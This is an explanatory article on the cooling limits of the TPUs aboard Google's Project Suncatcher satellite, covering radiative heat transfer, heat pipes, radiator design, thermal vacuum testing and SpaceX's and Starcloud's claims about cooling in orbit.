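# Heat limits on the AI chips aboard Google's Suncatcher satellite

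## Google's test satellite and why it can cool only by radiating heat

Project Suncatcher is a Google research project that tests whether satellites can do the work of AI data centers. Its first satellite went into orbit on 1 October 2026 with four Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), machine learning chips that Google designed and already uses in its data centers on Earth. At the end of that month, the satellite returned its first answer to a prompt sent from the ground. Accounts of the mission disagree about why the chips can compute only in short runs, and heat is one of the two explanations given. A satellite has no air or water around it to carry heat away, so all the heat from its electronics must eventually leave as infrared radiation.

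Engineers call a satellite, or a group of linked satellites, that does this kind of work an orbital data center. In Google's first description of the project, *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), Travis Beals, the senior director who leads it, proposed solar-powered satellites that carry TPUs and exchange data by light beam. The attraction is the sunlight in their orbits, where a solar panel can produce up to eight times as much energy as on the ground. Panels on the ground produce no power at night, and air and cloud dim the light even at noon.

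### The satellite and its first answer

Google built the satellite with Planet, a company that photographs the Earth with more than 200 satellites. It is about the size of a refrigerator, according to NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026), and the goal is to operate it for a year. Beals told NPR that the mission is "a very minimal test" of whether the chips can run in space at all. In *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*, Beals (2026) announced on launch day that the satellite flew on Transporter-18, a SpaceX rocket mission shared by many customers. It launched on a Falcon 9 from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*.

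Information Age's *Pings in space* (2026) reported that the satellite now circles at an altitude of about 800 km on a path that runs from pole to pole. Its orbit is sun-synchronous, which means it keeps a nearly fixed angle to the Sun. The extra pull of Earth's equatorial bulge slowly turns the plane of a near-polar orbit, and at the right height and tilt the plane turns by about one degree a day, which matches Earth's movement around the Sun. If the plane also follows the line between day and night, the satellite is always above places near dawn or dusk. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026), a design study for a much larger machine, relies on this orbit for unbroken sunlight. NPR reported that Suncatcher's panels will also almost never be in the shade, so the satellite can do without heavy batteries.

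Suncatcher is in sunlight almost constantly, so it has almost no time to cool in Earth's shadow. An ordinary satellite at low altitude spends roughly a third of each orbit there.

The solar panels supply up to 1 kilowatt of electric power, about as much as a small room heater uses. That is enough to run only one of the satellite's four TPUs at a time, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*. The TPUs are probably Trillium, Google's sixth-generation chip. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) reports that Google exposed Trillium to ionizing radiation on the ground, and Information Age names it as the building block of the large data centers that Google hopes will follow. However, neither source identifies the four flight units as Trillium.

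Engineers spent about three weeks checking the satellite's systems before they gave it any AI work. Then, as it passed over a ground station, they sent a prompt asking Gemma 4, a Google language model already stored on board, for a haiku about being in space. The satellite sent the poem back while flying over Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic. In *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, Beals (2026) announced it on 30 October as the "first-ever AI response from a data center class TPU in orbit". The claim applies only to TPUs, since Starcloud, an American startup, had put an Nvidia H100, another data-center chip, into orbit in November 2025 and run a Google model on it.

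Writing a three-line poem is also a very light load for the chips. It tested the power supply, the software and the radio link, but Google could have learned little from it about cooling. Tests now under way will examine how the chips perform under thermal stress and radiation, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's First Data Center Satellite Is Online and Writing Poetry* (2026). These tests must also fit into short runs, which NPR says are limited to 15 minutes by heat and Stanciuc says are limited to about 20 minutes by electric power.

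### Three ways for heat to move

A chip does no mechanical work, so nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat as current meets resistance in its transistors and wiring. A few watts may leave the satellite through its radio antenna, but the rest stays on board as heat. A satellite that uses 1 kilowatt therefore has a heat load (the heat, in watts, that its cooling system must remove) of close to 1 kilowatt.

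When hardware gains heat faster than it loses it, its temperature rises at a rate that depends on its heat capacity, the energy needed to warm it by one degree. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes a severe case in which a 25 kg computing module producing 5 kilowatts of heat loses its cooling and warms by 0.4 °C every second. If the electronics started 25 °C below their temperature limit, they would reach it in about a minute. The temperature stops rising only when heat leaves as fast as it arrives, which engineers call steady state. A chip that runs continuously must reach steady state at a temperature it can survive.

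Heat can travel by conduction, by convection or by radiation.

Conduction transfers energy between neighbouring particles inside a material, or between two materials in contact, without moving the material itself. This is how the handle of a metal spoon warms in hot tea. For a bar or a wall, the heat flow in watts equals kAΔT/L, where k is the conductivity of the material, A the area of its cross-section, ΔT the temperature difference between its ends and L the distance between them. Frangi (2025) notes in *Novel Numerical Methods for Accurate Space Thermal Analysis* that conduction needs a material medium, so it cannot carry heat between two bodies separated by a vacuum. A satellite in orbit touches no other body, so it cannot lose heat by conduction.

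Conduction still matters inside the satellite, where heat has to get from a biscuit-sized chip to a panel on the outside. But if an aluminium bar half a metre long and ten square centimetres in cross-section carried 100 watts, its hot end would be 250 °C hotter than its cold end, assuming a conductivity of about 200 watts per metre per degree. No chip would survive that, so spacecraft designers often use heat pipes, sealed tubes that move heat by evaporating a fluid at one end and condensing it at the other.

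In convection, air or water next to a hot surface warms up and flows away with the heat, and cooler fluid takes its place. Nearly every computer on Earth is cooled this way, either by a fan or by chilled water in a metal plate on top of the chip. The atmosphere at 800 km is far too thin to cool a satellite by convection. Pumps can still move liquid around a closed loop on board. The design in the tether study just mentioned sends water through thin aluminium tubes in its radiator panels, with graphite fins to spread the heat. But the loop itself only moves heat from one part of the spacecraft to another and doesn't remove any from the spacecraft.

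That leaves radiation as the satellite's only way to lose heat. Every warm surface gives off electromagnetic waves because the charged particles in it are always in thermal motion. At the temperature of a chip, most of these waves are infrared, which is invisible but can be felt near a hot stove. They can travel through a vacuum, as sunlight does on its way to Earth. Spacecraft shed heat this way from panels called radiators.

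How quickly an object cools depends on how well its surroundings take up heat, as well as on how cold they are. A winter wind chills a person quickly because cold air keeps arriving at the skin and carrying heat away. In space, a thermometer left in deep shadow, far from any planet, would eventually fall to about 3 degrees above absolute zero, but it would cool slowly because almost nothing touches it. A vacuum flask keeps coffee hot for hours on the same principle, with a vacuum between its two walls. *Project Suncatcher*, a page from the educational publisher McGraw Hill, makes a common mistake when it lists as a benefit that space is already cold, so the processors need no cooling.

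Heat can radiate from the satellite without air, but convection is impossible. Information Age wrongly says that heat does not radiate away because there is no air, though the same article correctly describes how Suncatcher's flat panels emit the TPUs' heat into space as infrared.

The cold of space helps a radiator in one respect. A panel at 20 °C in a room at 20 °C absorbs as much infrared from the walls as it emits, so it loses no net heat. The empty sky returns only a few millionths of a watt per square metre, so essentially all the infrared a radiator emits toward deep space cools it. The most it can emit depends mainly on its temperature.

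### How much heat a panel can radiate

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the amount:

P = εσAT⁴

P is the power that the surface radiates, in watts. A is its area in square metres. T is its absolute temperature in kelvins, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273. σ (sigma) is a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε (epsilon) is the fraction, from 0 to 1, of the power that an ideal radiator of the same area would radiate at the same temperature.

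One side of a one-square-metre panel with an emissivity of 0.9, a typical value for white paint, radiates about 376 watts at 20 °C (0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 293⁴, where 293 is the temperature in kelvin). At 60 °C, or 333 K, it radiates about 627 watts. If the other side also has a clear view of space, the panel radiates twice as much.

| Panel temperature | Heat radiated by one side of 1 m², emissivity 0.9 | Compared with 20 °C |
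|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 283 W | 0.75 times |
| 20 °C | 376 W | 1 |
| 40 °C | 490 W | 1.30 times |
| 60 °C | 627 W | 1.67 times |
| 80 °C | 792 W | 2.11 times |
| 100 °C | 988 W | 2.63 times |

Radiated power rises steeply with temperature because the number of photons a surface emits grows with the cube of its absolute temperature, and their average energy grows in proportion to that temperature. Together, these make the power grow with the fourth power of the absolute temperature. Going from 20 °C to 60 °C raises the absolute temperature by only 14 percent but the radiated power by about 67 percent.

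Designers therefore want their radiators as hot as possible. The *Operations, Maintenance* study calculates that a radiator at 400 K (127 °C) emits 1.71 times as much heat as one at 350 K (77 °C). But it also notes that the chip must be hotter than the radiator, because heat flows only from hotter to colder, and that the temperature drops at every stage between them (the chip's package, the metal plate it sits on, the coolant). If a chip has to stay below 90 °C and the temperature drops 30 degrees along the way, the radiator cannot run above 60 °C.

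Radiation removes less heat than convection. By the usual engineering rules of thumb, air from a fan removes 1,000 to 10,000 watts from a square metre of surface that is 40 degrees warmer than the air, and flowing water can remove far more. In orbit, the same surface at 60 °C radiates 627 watts. Information Age puts the heat coming off a TPU at more than 100,000 watts per square metre and the capacity of a radiator at around 300, so the radiator would have to be more than 300 times as large as the chip's hot surface. Without a radiator, a chip with an emissivity of 0.9 would have to reach about 900 °C to radiate the same heat.

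Emissivity is the other term that a designer can influence. Polished metal has an emissivity of around 0.05, so a polished panel at 60 °C would radiate only about 35 watts per square metre. Painting the metal raises its emissivity. The Heinrich Hertz Institute, a German research institute, instead uses very short laser pulses to give the metal's surface a fine structure. Fraunhofer's *Efficiently Cooling Satellite Components in Space* (2026) reports that metal with this structure cools significantly better. This helps parts that would otherwise be bare metal, but a painted radiator has little to gain, because raising emissivity from 0.9 to a perfect 1 increases the heat radiated by only 11 percent. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) leaves emissivity out of the formula for simplicity, which makes a good radiator look only about a tenth better than it is.

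Temperature and emissivity are both near their practical limits, so the remaining way to radiate more heat is to enlarge the radiator. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, therefore treats cooling such satellites as a problem of radiator area.

### Heat that comes in from the Sun and the Earth

In orbit near Earth, the panel absorbs heat as well as emitting it. The absorbed heat reduces how much the panel can remove from the chips.

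Direct sunlight is by far the strongest source. Above the atmosphere, it delivers about 1,361 watts per square metre to a surface directly facing the Sun, varying by about 3 percent either way over the year as Earth's distance from the Sun changes. Earth also reflects some of that sunlight back into space. The reflected share, called albedo, averages about 0.3; *Development and ground demonstration of a Modular Astrobiological Experiments (MAEx) payload* (2026), which models the temperature of a small biology experiment in low orbit, uses 0.34. Earth also emits infrared day and night, averaging about 240 watts per square metre at the top of the atmosphere. At an altitude of 800 km, Earth fills less of the view than it does just above the atmosphere, so a panel facing straight down receives about 190 watts per square metre.

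How much sunlight a panel absorbs depends on its surface. The MAEx model assumes a material that absorbs only 14 percent of the sunlight falling on it but has an infrared emissivity of 0.924. This is possible because a surface must absorb and emit equally well only at the same wavelength. The Sun's surface is at about 5,500 °C, and most of its light has wavelengths below 3 micrometres, while a panel at 60 °C emits mainly around 9 micrometres. A coating can therefore reflect most sunlight and still emit infrared well. White paint does this, and so do optical solar reflectors, which are tiles of quartz over a layer of metal. Sunlight passes through the quartz and reflects off the metal, while the quartz emits infrared well.

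The table compares this kind of coated panel, which absorbs 14 percent of sunlight and 90 percent of infrared, with a black panel that absorbs 90 percent of both.

| Source of heat | Arriving, per m² | Absorbed by coated panel | Absorbed by black panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sunlight, panel facing the Sun | 1,361 W | 191 W | 1,225 W |
| Sunlight reflected by Earth, panel facing Earth at midday | about 300 W | about 40 W | about 270 W |
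| Earth's own infrared, panel facing Earth at 800 km | about 190 W | about 170 W | about 170 W |

A black panel facing the Sun would heat the satellite instead of cooling it, because it absorbs 1,225 watts per square metre on that side and radiates only 627 at 60 °C. The coated panel in the same position absorbs 191 watts per square metre, which leaves it able to radiate about 436 watts per square metre of heat from the chips.

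Turning the radiator panel helps more than any coating. A flat panel receives less sunlight as it tilts away from the Sun, and when it is edge-on, both faces receive almost no sunlight and point toward dark space. The coating is still useful because the alignment is never perfect, the satellite sometimes has to turn, and sunlight reflects off Earth and other parts of the spacecraft. A dawn-dusk orbit makes it easy to keep the radiator edge-on. The Sun is always on the same side of the satellite, so a radiator mounted at right angles to the solar panels stays edge-on as long as the solar panels face the Sun. Light reflected from Earth is also weak in this orbit because the ground below is in twilight.

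*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference* describes another layout, in which the solar cells, chips and radiator form one thin panel. The panel must face the Sun to make any power, but the machine is much simpler, with no moving parts in its cooling system.

Earth's infrared is harder to avoid because its wavelengths are nearly the same as those the radiator emits, so any coating that radiates heat well also absorbs Earth's infrared well. On a coated panel, this infrared can add almost as much heat as full sunlight, as the table shows. Orientation again helps. At 800 km, a panel edge-on to both the Earth and the Sun absorbs roughly 50 watts of infrared per square metre on each face, compared with about 170 for a face pointed straight down.

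The *Operations, Maintenance* study calculates a radiator's net heat loss from both emission and absorption. Its radiator has an emissivity of 0.9 and runs at 350 K, so each square metre would emit 766 watts with an open view of space. The study deducts 15 percent for an imperfect view, then 150 watts for heat absorbed from the surroundings, which leaves about 500 watts. The same deductions reduce the figure for the panel at 60 °C from 627 watts to about 383, and for the panel at 20 °C from 376 to about 170. The figure of around 300 watts in Information Age is therefore reasonable for a radiator between those two temperatures.

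Absorbed heat puts a cool radiator at a greater disadvantage than the law alone suggests, because it offsets the same 150 watts of output whether the panel is cool or hot. Warming the panel from 20 °C to 60 °C multiplies the heat it emits by 1.7, but multiplies its net output, after absorbed heat is subtracted, by 2.3. With no chips to cool, a panel under these conditions would settle at about −30 °C, where it emits exactly as much heat as it absorbs. This is still far warmer than the near-absolute zero of deep space.

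Such calculations carry a fair amount of error because surfaces age, parts of a spacecraft exchange radiation with one another, and joints conduct heat better or worse than designed. In one test case, Frangi found that including the diffuse reflection of light, which simpler models ignore, lowered a plate's predicted temperature by 4 °C. Under the European Space Agency's guidelines for CubeSats, small satellites of standard size, engineers should allow for a modelling uncertainty of 15 °C. For a radiator that could run at 60 °C, that margin means planning for 45 °C, where each square metre emits 17 percent less heat.

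## Google's view: lighter cooling hardware can be developed

Google plans to cool TPUs in orbit with heat pipes and radiators, which satellites have used for decades, and to make that hardware lighter as the project grows. *Behind Project Suncatcher, our moonshot to put AI in space* (Beals, 2026), published on 24 September 2026, a week before the launch, describes how the team tests its hardware for space and designs cooling systems for the chips. The post calls cooling "a crucial research challenge", according to NPR, and its approaches include combining pipes and radiators to draw heat away from the chips.

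Beals told NPR that the radiators now flying are among the heaviest components on the current mission. Heavier satellites cost more to launch. He said his team is working on more efficient ways to cool chips, but NPR did not specify them. The Chinese technology site 快科技, in *4枚TPU芯片上天！谷歌太空AI首秀* (2026), reported that the heat has to travel along heat pipes to a radiator, so heat pipes are very probably aboard too. Neither outlet gives their number, size or working fluid.

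### The 2025 proposal

The cooling plan is about a year older than the satellite. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) proposed using heat pipes and radiators, with the equipment at "nominal temperatures", which presumably means the temperatures at which TPUs run on Earth. At those temperatures, Google can fly the chips it already makes, but it has to launch larger radiators than hotter chips would need.

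The paper contains detailed calculations for laser links, formation flying and launch prices, and measurements of how Trillium withstands radiation, but no calculations for cooling. It only briefly states that a solution needs better contact materials between the chips and the cooling hardware, and a way to carry heat to the radiators, preferably without moving parts. Moving parts are a reliability concern because nobody can replace a failed pump in orbit the way technicians replace failed TPUs by hand in a data center on Earth.

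Agüera y Arcas and colleagues left thermal management to later experiments in space, along with repairs and fast links to the ground. In the project's first announcement, Beals wrote that fundamental physics does not rule out computing in space, and listed thermal management among the remaining engineering challenges. Google had no thermal design of its own to show in 2025, so its confidence about cooling rested on the physics and on the satellite industry's long experience with cooling hardware.

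### From the chip to the radiator

On Earth, a TPU sits between heatsinks, metal blocks that take heat from the chip and pass it to moving air or liquid. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues left the heatsinks in place when they exposed a Trillium TPU to a proton beam, so that the chip could run at full power. One heatsink covered the top of the board, and the one underneath was about 3 mm of copper or 10 mm of aluminium. In orbit, the heatsinks need another way to pass on the heat.

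Spacecraft usually carry heat from a chip through a thin contact material into a metal plate, then along heat pipes to the radiator. Google's hardware probably follows this order, but the numbers that follow are general engineering estimates for an imaginary chip. The chip gives off 300 watts through 30 square centimetres, or 100,000 watts per square metre, which is about the heat flow that Information Age reported for a TPU.

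The contact material matters more in a vacuum than in air. Two metal surfaces that look flat touch only at their high points, over perhaps one or two percent of their area. On Earth, air in the gaps carries much of the heat across. In a vacuum, almost no heat crosses the gaps, and a bare bolted joint could easily leave the chip 50 °C hotter than the plate, roughly twice the difference in air. A soft pad or paste a tenth of a millimetre thick fills the gaps and cuts the difference to about 2 °C. The material also has to last in orbit, and some greases slowly evaporate in a vacuum, which dries out the joint and can leave a film on nearby lenses or on the radiator's white paint.

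Engineers call the metal plate a cold plate. In a data center, water often runs through it. On a satellite without pumps, heat pipes run through or along it instead, and the plate mainly spreads the heat over a larger area before the pipes absorb it.

The last part of the chain is the radiator, often a thin metal sheet with heat pipes attached at intervals. Heat conducts sideways from the pipes through the sheet and radiates away as it goes, so the sheet is cooler farther from the pipes. If the pipes are 20 cm apart and keep a 1 mm aluminium sheet at 60 °C where they touch it, the temperature falls to about 36 °C halfway between them. The sheet then radiates about 82 percent of the heat it would if all of it were at 60 °C.

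| Part of the path | Assumed hardware | Temperature drop |
|---|---|---|
| Chip to plate | 0.1 mm of contact material | 2 °C |
| Through the plate | 5 mm of aluminium | 2.5 °C |
| Along the heat pipes | three pipes carrying 100 W each | about 5 °C |
| Across the radiator | 1 mm aluminium sheet, pipes 20 cm apart | up to 24 °C |

Another temperature drop, often around 10 °C, occurs inside the chip's package, but the largest drop in this example is in the radiator sheet. A thicker sheet would reduce that drop but add weight to a part that is already one of the heaviest on the satellite.

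### How a heat pipe works

A heat pipe is a sealed tube containing a small amount of liquid. A porous lining or a set of fine grooves, called the wick, runs along the inner wall and holds the liquid. The rest of the tube contains only the liquid's vapour. Satellites commonly use aluminium tubes filled with ammonia.

Heat from the plate enters one end of the pipe and evaporates liquid from the wick. Evaporation absorbs a lot of energy without raising the temperature. To absorb 100 watts, the pipe has to evaporate less than a tenth of a gram of ammonia per second, whereas a pumped loop whose water warms by 10 °C would need to move about 2.4 grams per second.

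The new vapour slightly raises the pressure at the hot end, which pushes vapour toward the cold end without a fan or pump. There, the radiator keeps the wall a little cooler, so the vapour condenses on it and releases the energy it absorbed when it evaporated. A liquid's boiling point depends on pressure, and the pressure is nearly equal along the tube, so the temperature is too. Most of the 5 °C drop in the table occurs where the heat crosses the wall and wick at each end. The temperature fell by 250 °C along the half-metre aluminium bar described earlier, which carried the same 100 watts and would weigh roughly ten times as much as the pipe.

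The liquid then returns to the hot end by capillary action, the same way a paper towel soaks up a spill. Evaporation at the hot end makes the liquid's surface sink into the wick's pores or grooves and curve inward. Surface tension across that curve lowers the pressure in the liquid, which draws more liquid along the wick from the cold end. Heat drives the whole cycle, and more heat makes it run faster.

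In a typical grooved heat pipe, capillary action can lift ammonia only about a centimetre against gravity, so on Earth the pipe stops working if its hot end is much higher than its cold end. In orbit the liquid is weightless, so the same weak pull can return it to the hot end over a metre or more.

The wick's pull has a maximum, which depends on the liquid and the size of the pores. As the heat load grows, liquid and vapour flow faster in opposite directions and friction increases. At some point, the wick can no longer return liquid as fast as the heat evaporates it. The hot end then dries out, its temperature climbs quickly, and the chip must slow down or stop. The wick usually refills once the load falls, so the damage need not be permanent. Manufacturers rate pipes in watt-metres, heat multiplied by distance, because friction grows with both. A pipe rated at 150 watt-metres can carry 300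 watts over half a metre or 150 watts over one metre.

Too much heat in one spot can cause a different failure, in which bubbles form inside the wick and block the liquid, even if the pipe could carry the total load. A TPU's heat is concentrated enough to make this a concern, which is one reason for the spreading plate. Designers can also use a vapour chamber, a flat, wide heat pipe that spreads heat in all directions under the chip.

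If a satellite's TPUs spend much of their time idle, its heat pipes also need a fluid that works when the radiator is cold. With no chips to cool, the radiator may settle at about −30 °C, as calculated earlier. Water would freeze at that temperature and might not thaw quickly enough when the chips started, while ammonia stays liquid down to −78 °C.

### Making the hardware lighter

The best argument for Beals's view that his team can improve on the present radiators is that no physical law sets how much a radiator must weigh per square metre. The radiation law sets only the area it needs at a given temperature.

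Halving the thickness of the aluminium sheet in the example above, from 1 mm to 0.5 mm, would halve its weight. The metal between the pipes would be colder, so the radiator would emit about 13 percent less heat, but the heat removed per kilogram of sheet would still rise by roughly 70 percent. The radiator would have to be larger to make up for the lost output, and a thinner sheet would not make the pipes, joints and supports lighter. A very thin sheet may also not survive the vibration of a launch. But achieving even part of this gain would reduce the weight of one of the heaviest parts of the satellite.

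Lighter heat pipes exist too. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), with the companies ThermAvant and Maxar, developed oscillating heat pipes, and one flew on a Maxar-built satellite in the second quarter of 2021. AFRL (2021) presented them as a lightweight, efficient way to control the temperature of spacecraft that are smaller but use more power. An oscillating heat pipe has no wick. Instead, a narrow channel, partly filled with liquid, winds back and forth between the hot and cold ends. Surface tension breaks the liquid into short plugs with vapour bubbles between them. The bubbles expand at the hot end and shrink at the cold end, which pushes the plugs back and forth, and the moving plugs carry heat. Engineers can cut such channels into a thin plate that also serves as structure. The flight shows that spacecraft builders can improve on ordinary heat pipes, but it is not evidence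 of whether Google uses this kind.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe Google's current design as fairly conventional, with the computer, solar panels and radiator as separate parts. In the longer term, they expect mass production to favour a single part that does all three jobs, much as smartphones led manufacturers to combine many chips into one. They also argue that saving weight will always matter, because even a fully reusable rocket burns fuel for every kilogram it lifts.

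A Google patent describes one form that lighter cooling hardware could take. The company filed it in May 2025, six months before announcing Suncatcher, and the patent office granted it on 10 November 2026. Nebula's *Google patents satellite module with built-in AI chip and solar cooling*, an entry in an online patent tracker, reproduces the abstract and the first claim. In the design, solar cells cover one side of a panel, and wiring on the other side distributes their power. A machine learning chip sits next to the panel, and a layer containing several heat pipes absorbs and radiates the chip's heat. The patent does not show that the satellite now in orbit is built this way, and the weight of that satellite's radiators suggests a more conventional layout.

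If such a panel faces the Sun and absorbs 90 percent of the sunlight, it takes in 1,225 watts per square metre. At the efficiency that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume for Starlink's solar panels, about 270 of those watts become electricity. The chip turns that electricity back into heat, so the panel has to shed the same 1,225 watts whether or not the chip is running. If both faces radiate with an emissivity of 0.9, the panel settles at about 58 °C, or about 64 °C with Earth's infrared included. A chip with a limit of 90 °C could work under those conditions, since 26 degrees would remain for the temperature drops between chip and panel.

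The calculation assumes that the heat spreads evenly, which is the difficult part. A 300-watt chip would need the output of about 1.1 square metres of solar panel, and heat pipes would have to spread the heat from an area the size of a biscuit across that whole panel. The panel would also stay near 60 °C, whereas a separate radiator turned edge-on to the Sun can run cooler if the chips require it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that integrated satellites might eventually use a different kind of computer, based on neural cellular automata, in which many small units each respond only to their neighbours. They do not propose this as a cooling method, but a computer spread thinly across a panel would produce its heat where the panel could radiate it, and would need far less hardware to move the heat.

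Google's choice of many small satellites over one giant structure also helps by keeping heat pipes short. But the satellites would have to fly close together, and each would block a little of its neighbours' view of cold space. In the paper's example, 81 satellites fly in a cluster with a radius of 1 km, and the nearest neighbours are 100 to 200 metres apart. At 100 metres, a satellite with 100 square metres of panel would block at most about 0.3 percent of a radiator's outgoing heat. The effect would matter only in much denser clusters, and the paper's warning about it applies to those.

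### What a thermal vacuum test can show

Before launch, Google tested the satellite in a thermal vacuum chamber, according to the caption of a Google photograph that NPR published. The caption gives no temperatures, test durations or results.

In a test of this kind, engineers pump the air out of a sealed chamber and usually cool its inner walls with liquid nitrogen. Walls at −180 °C emit only about 4 watts of infrared per square metre, less than 1 percent of what a radiator at 60 °C emits, so for the radiator they are a good substitute for deep space. Heaters or lamps simulate the heat from the Sun and the Earth. The engineers run the electronics at a known power until the temperatures stop changing, then use the measurements to correct their computer model of the satellite. They also repeatedly heat and cool the hardware to its temperature extremes to find parts that fail.

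Tests in a vacuum chamber can reveal a poor joint between chip and plate that would go unnoticed in air. They can also measure how long a chip runs before it reaches its temperature limit. NPR reported the 15-minute limit on launch day, weeks before a TPU did any work in orbit, so the figure must have come from calculations or ground tests. Results from flight could still change it.

Gravity still acts on a satellite in a test chamber, which makes heat pipes particularly hard to test. If a pipe's hot end is lower than its cold end, gravity returns the liquid and the pipe performs better than it will in space. If the hot end is higher, the pipe may not work at all. Engineers therefore try to keep pipes level to within a few millimetres, but a satellite with pipes running in several directions cannot have all of them level at once. A few weeks in a chamber also cannot reproduce the effects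 of years in orbit. Ultraviolet light darkens a radiator's white paint, so it absorbs more sunlight, and stray gas slowly builds up in heat pipes and can block their cold ends.

Google makes a similar point in general terms. 快科技 reported that some of the tests have to take place in space because ground simulation cannot fully replace them.

### Tests in orbit and the satellites planned for 2027

Google is now testing the TPUs under heat and radiation. 快科技 reported in mid-October that the data would also cover the effects of launch vibration and sharp temperature changes.

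Engineers can use even a short run to estimate how much a chip would warm in continuous operation. Under constant load, the chip warms quickly at first and then more slowly as the radiator gets hotter and sheds more heat. If it warmed by 10 °C in the first half of a 15-minute run and by 8 °C in the second half, it would eventually warm by about 50 °C in total. This estimate assumes that the whole satellite warms evenly, but the chip, plate and radiator warm at different speeds. For a reliable answer, engineers would need readings from all of them at several power levels. Google could collect these during the planned year of operation.

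Two more satellites are due in 2027. In November 2025, Beals announced that two prototypes would launch by early 2027 to test the TPUs and the laser links between satellites. Google has since launched one satellite to test the chips, and the next two will test their connection to each other, according to NPR. Planet will base the pair on its new Owl satellite design but with extended solar arrays, according to de Selding in *Dazzled by the vision of 1000s of satellites for orbital data centers*.

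The longer arrays should supply more electricity, and if the TPUs use it, the radiators will have to shed correspondingly more heat. The later clusters will need a much larger increase in cooling capacity, because Google envisions dozens of TPUs on each satellite. The satellite now in orbit carries four and has enough power to run only one at a time.

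## SpaceX's and Starcloud's view: orbit is a good place to cool chips

Each satellite in SpaceX's planned Starmind constellation would carry more than a hundred times Suncatcher's computing load, and the company presents cooling as a reason to put that load in orbit. Heat "radiates freely into the vacuum of space", according to the project's web page, *STARMIND*, so the satellites would need no chillers, cooling towers or fans. SpaceX says the power used for cooling would fall to roughly a tenth.

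Starcloud, the startup that put an Nvidia H100 into orbit in November 2025, makes a similar case, although its chief executive, Philip Johnston, talks more about the difficulties. Both companies have a commercial interest in making this case. SpaceX plans to sell Starmind's computing to customers on Earth, and Starcloud plans to run its second satellite as a commercial service.

### Cooling on Earth and in orbit

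A data center on Earth removes heat in two stages. Air or water carries the heat away from the chips, and equipment outside the computer hall then releases it into the atmosphere. The second stage accounts for much of the cost.

A chiller is a large refrigerator that makes cold water for the hall. It typically uses one kilowatt-hour of electricity to remove four or five kilowatt-hours of heat, which adds 20 to 25 percent to the electricity the chips use. A cooling tower needs less electricity because it cools water by letting some of it evaporate, but removing all the heat of a 120-kilowatt computer this way would consume about 4,300 litres of water a day. Dry coolers, which blow outside air over pipes, use no water but work poorly in hot weather. Operators often have to choose between using more water and more electricity.

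Johnston argues that orbit removes this choice. "We don't need to boil off huge amounts of fresh water" to cool the computers, he told O'Callaghan (2026) in *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space*. According to the same article, the world's data centers used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5 percent of global consumption. Only part of that electricity went to cooling.

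In orbit, the liquid that carries heat to the radiator circulates in a closed loop, so none is lost unless the loop leaks. The radiator needs no electricity to emit infrared, and the pumps need only a little. To carry 120 kilowatts in liquid ammonia that warms by 10 °C, the pumps would have to move about 2.6 kg per second. If the pressure drop around the loop is two atmospheres and the pumps are 50 percent efficient, that takes between 1 and 2 kilowatts, or a little over 1 percent of the computing load.

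SpaceX's order-of-magnitude saving is therefore plausible for a data center that depends on chillers. The saving is smaller for the most efficient data centers, which avoid chillers for most of the year and use less than a tenth as much electricity for cooling as for computing. SpaceX does not say which kind of data center it used for the comparison.

Orbit also has no heat waves. Engineers on Earth have to build enough cooling for the hottest day of the year, and some of it goes unused the rest of the time. A radiator kept edge-on to the Sun in a dawn-dusk orbit absorbs nearly the same amount of heat all year.

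### SpaceX's design for Starmind

SpaceX calls its first Starmind satellite AI1. The company's web page gives its basic dimensions, and press reports add details about its radiator and solar panels. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, has since described a larger version, which Jin (2026) reported in *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*.

| | First published design | Figures reported in October 2026 |
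|---|---|---|
| Computing load, average | 120 kW | about 160–210 kW |
| Computing load, peak | 150 kW | about 250 kW, with help from batteries |
| Wingspan | 70 m | more than 75 m |
| Height when deployed | 20 m | not given |
| Power per ton of satellite | 70 kW | not given |
| Solar panels | 150 kW | more than 250 kW |
| Radiator | up to 110 m² | not given |

Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft spans wider than a Boeing* and Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space* give the radiator area as 110 square metres. Neither outlet says whether that counts one face of the panels or both, and SpaceX's page gives no operating temperature, so nobody outside the company can check that the area is enough. If the average load has risen by a third or more since the first design, the radiator must have become larger or hotter.

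The solar panels produce 250 watts per square metre, according to Quartz (2026), so 150 kilowatts requires about 600 square metres of panels. The radiator would be less than a fifth as large, because a solar panel turns only a modest part of the sunlight into electricity, while one face of a radiator at 60 °C emits 627 watts per square metre before any deductions.

The argument that cooling in orbit can grow without limit is based on these proportions. If SpaceX doubles the area of the solar panels, the heat load doubles, and so does the radiator area needed at the same temperature. The ratio of radiator area to panel area stays the same however many satellites the company builds. On Earth, the local river or power grid may not be able to supply a data center that doubles in size.

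Moving the heat to the radiator is harder to scale. Google's plan relies on heat pipes, but a pipe rated at 150 watt-metres can carry only 30 watts over 5 metres. A satellite would need 4,000 of them to carry 120 kilowatts that far. AI1 instead uses pumped liquid, probably ammonia rather than water, as TechSpot suggested. A pump can fail, and a tiny meteoroid can puncture a tube and drain the coolant, so SpaceX plans spare pumping loops and shielding, which add weight.

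Tom's Hardware compared AI1 with the International Space Station, whose main cooling system removes about 70 kilowatts of heat through 422 square metres of radiator. AI1 would have to remove more than six times as much per square metre. The station's radiators run much colder than a computer's need to, which accounts for part of the difference.

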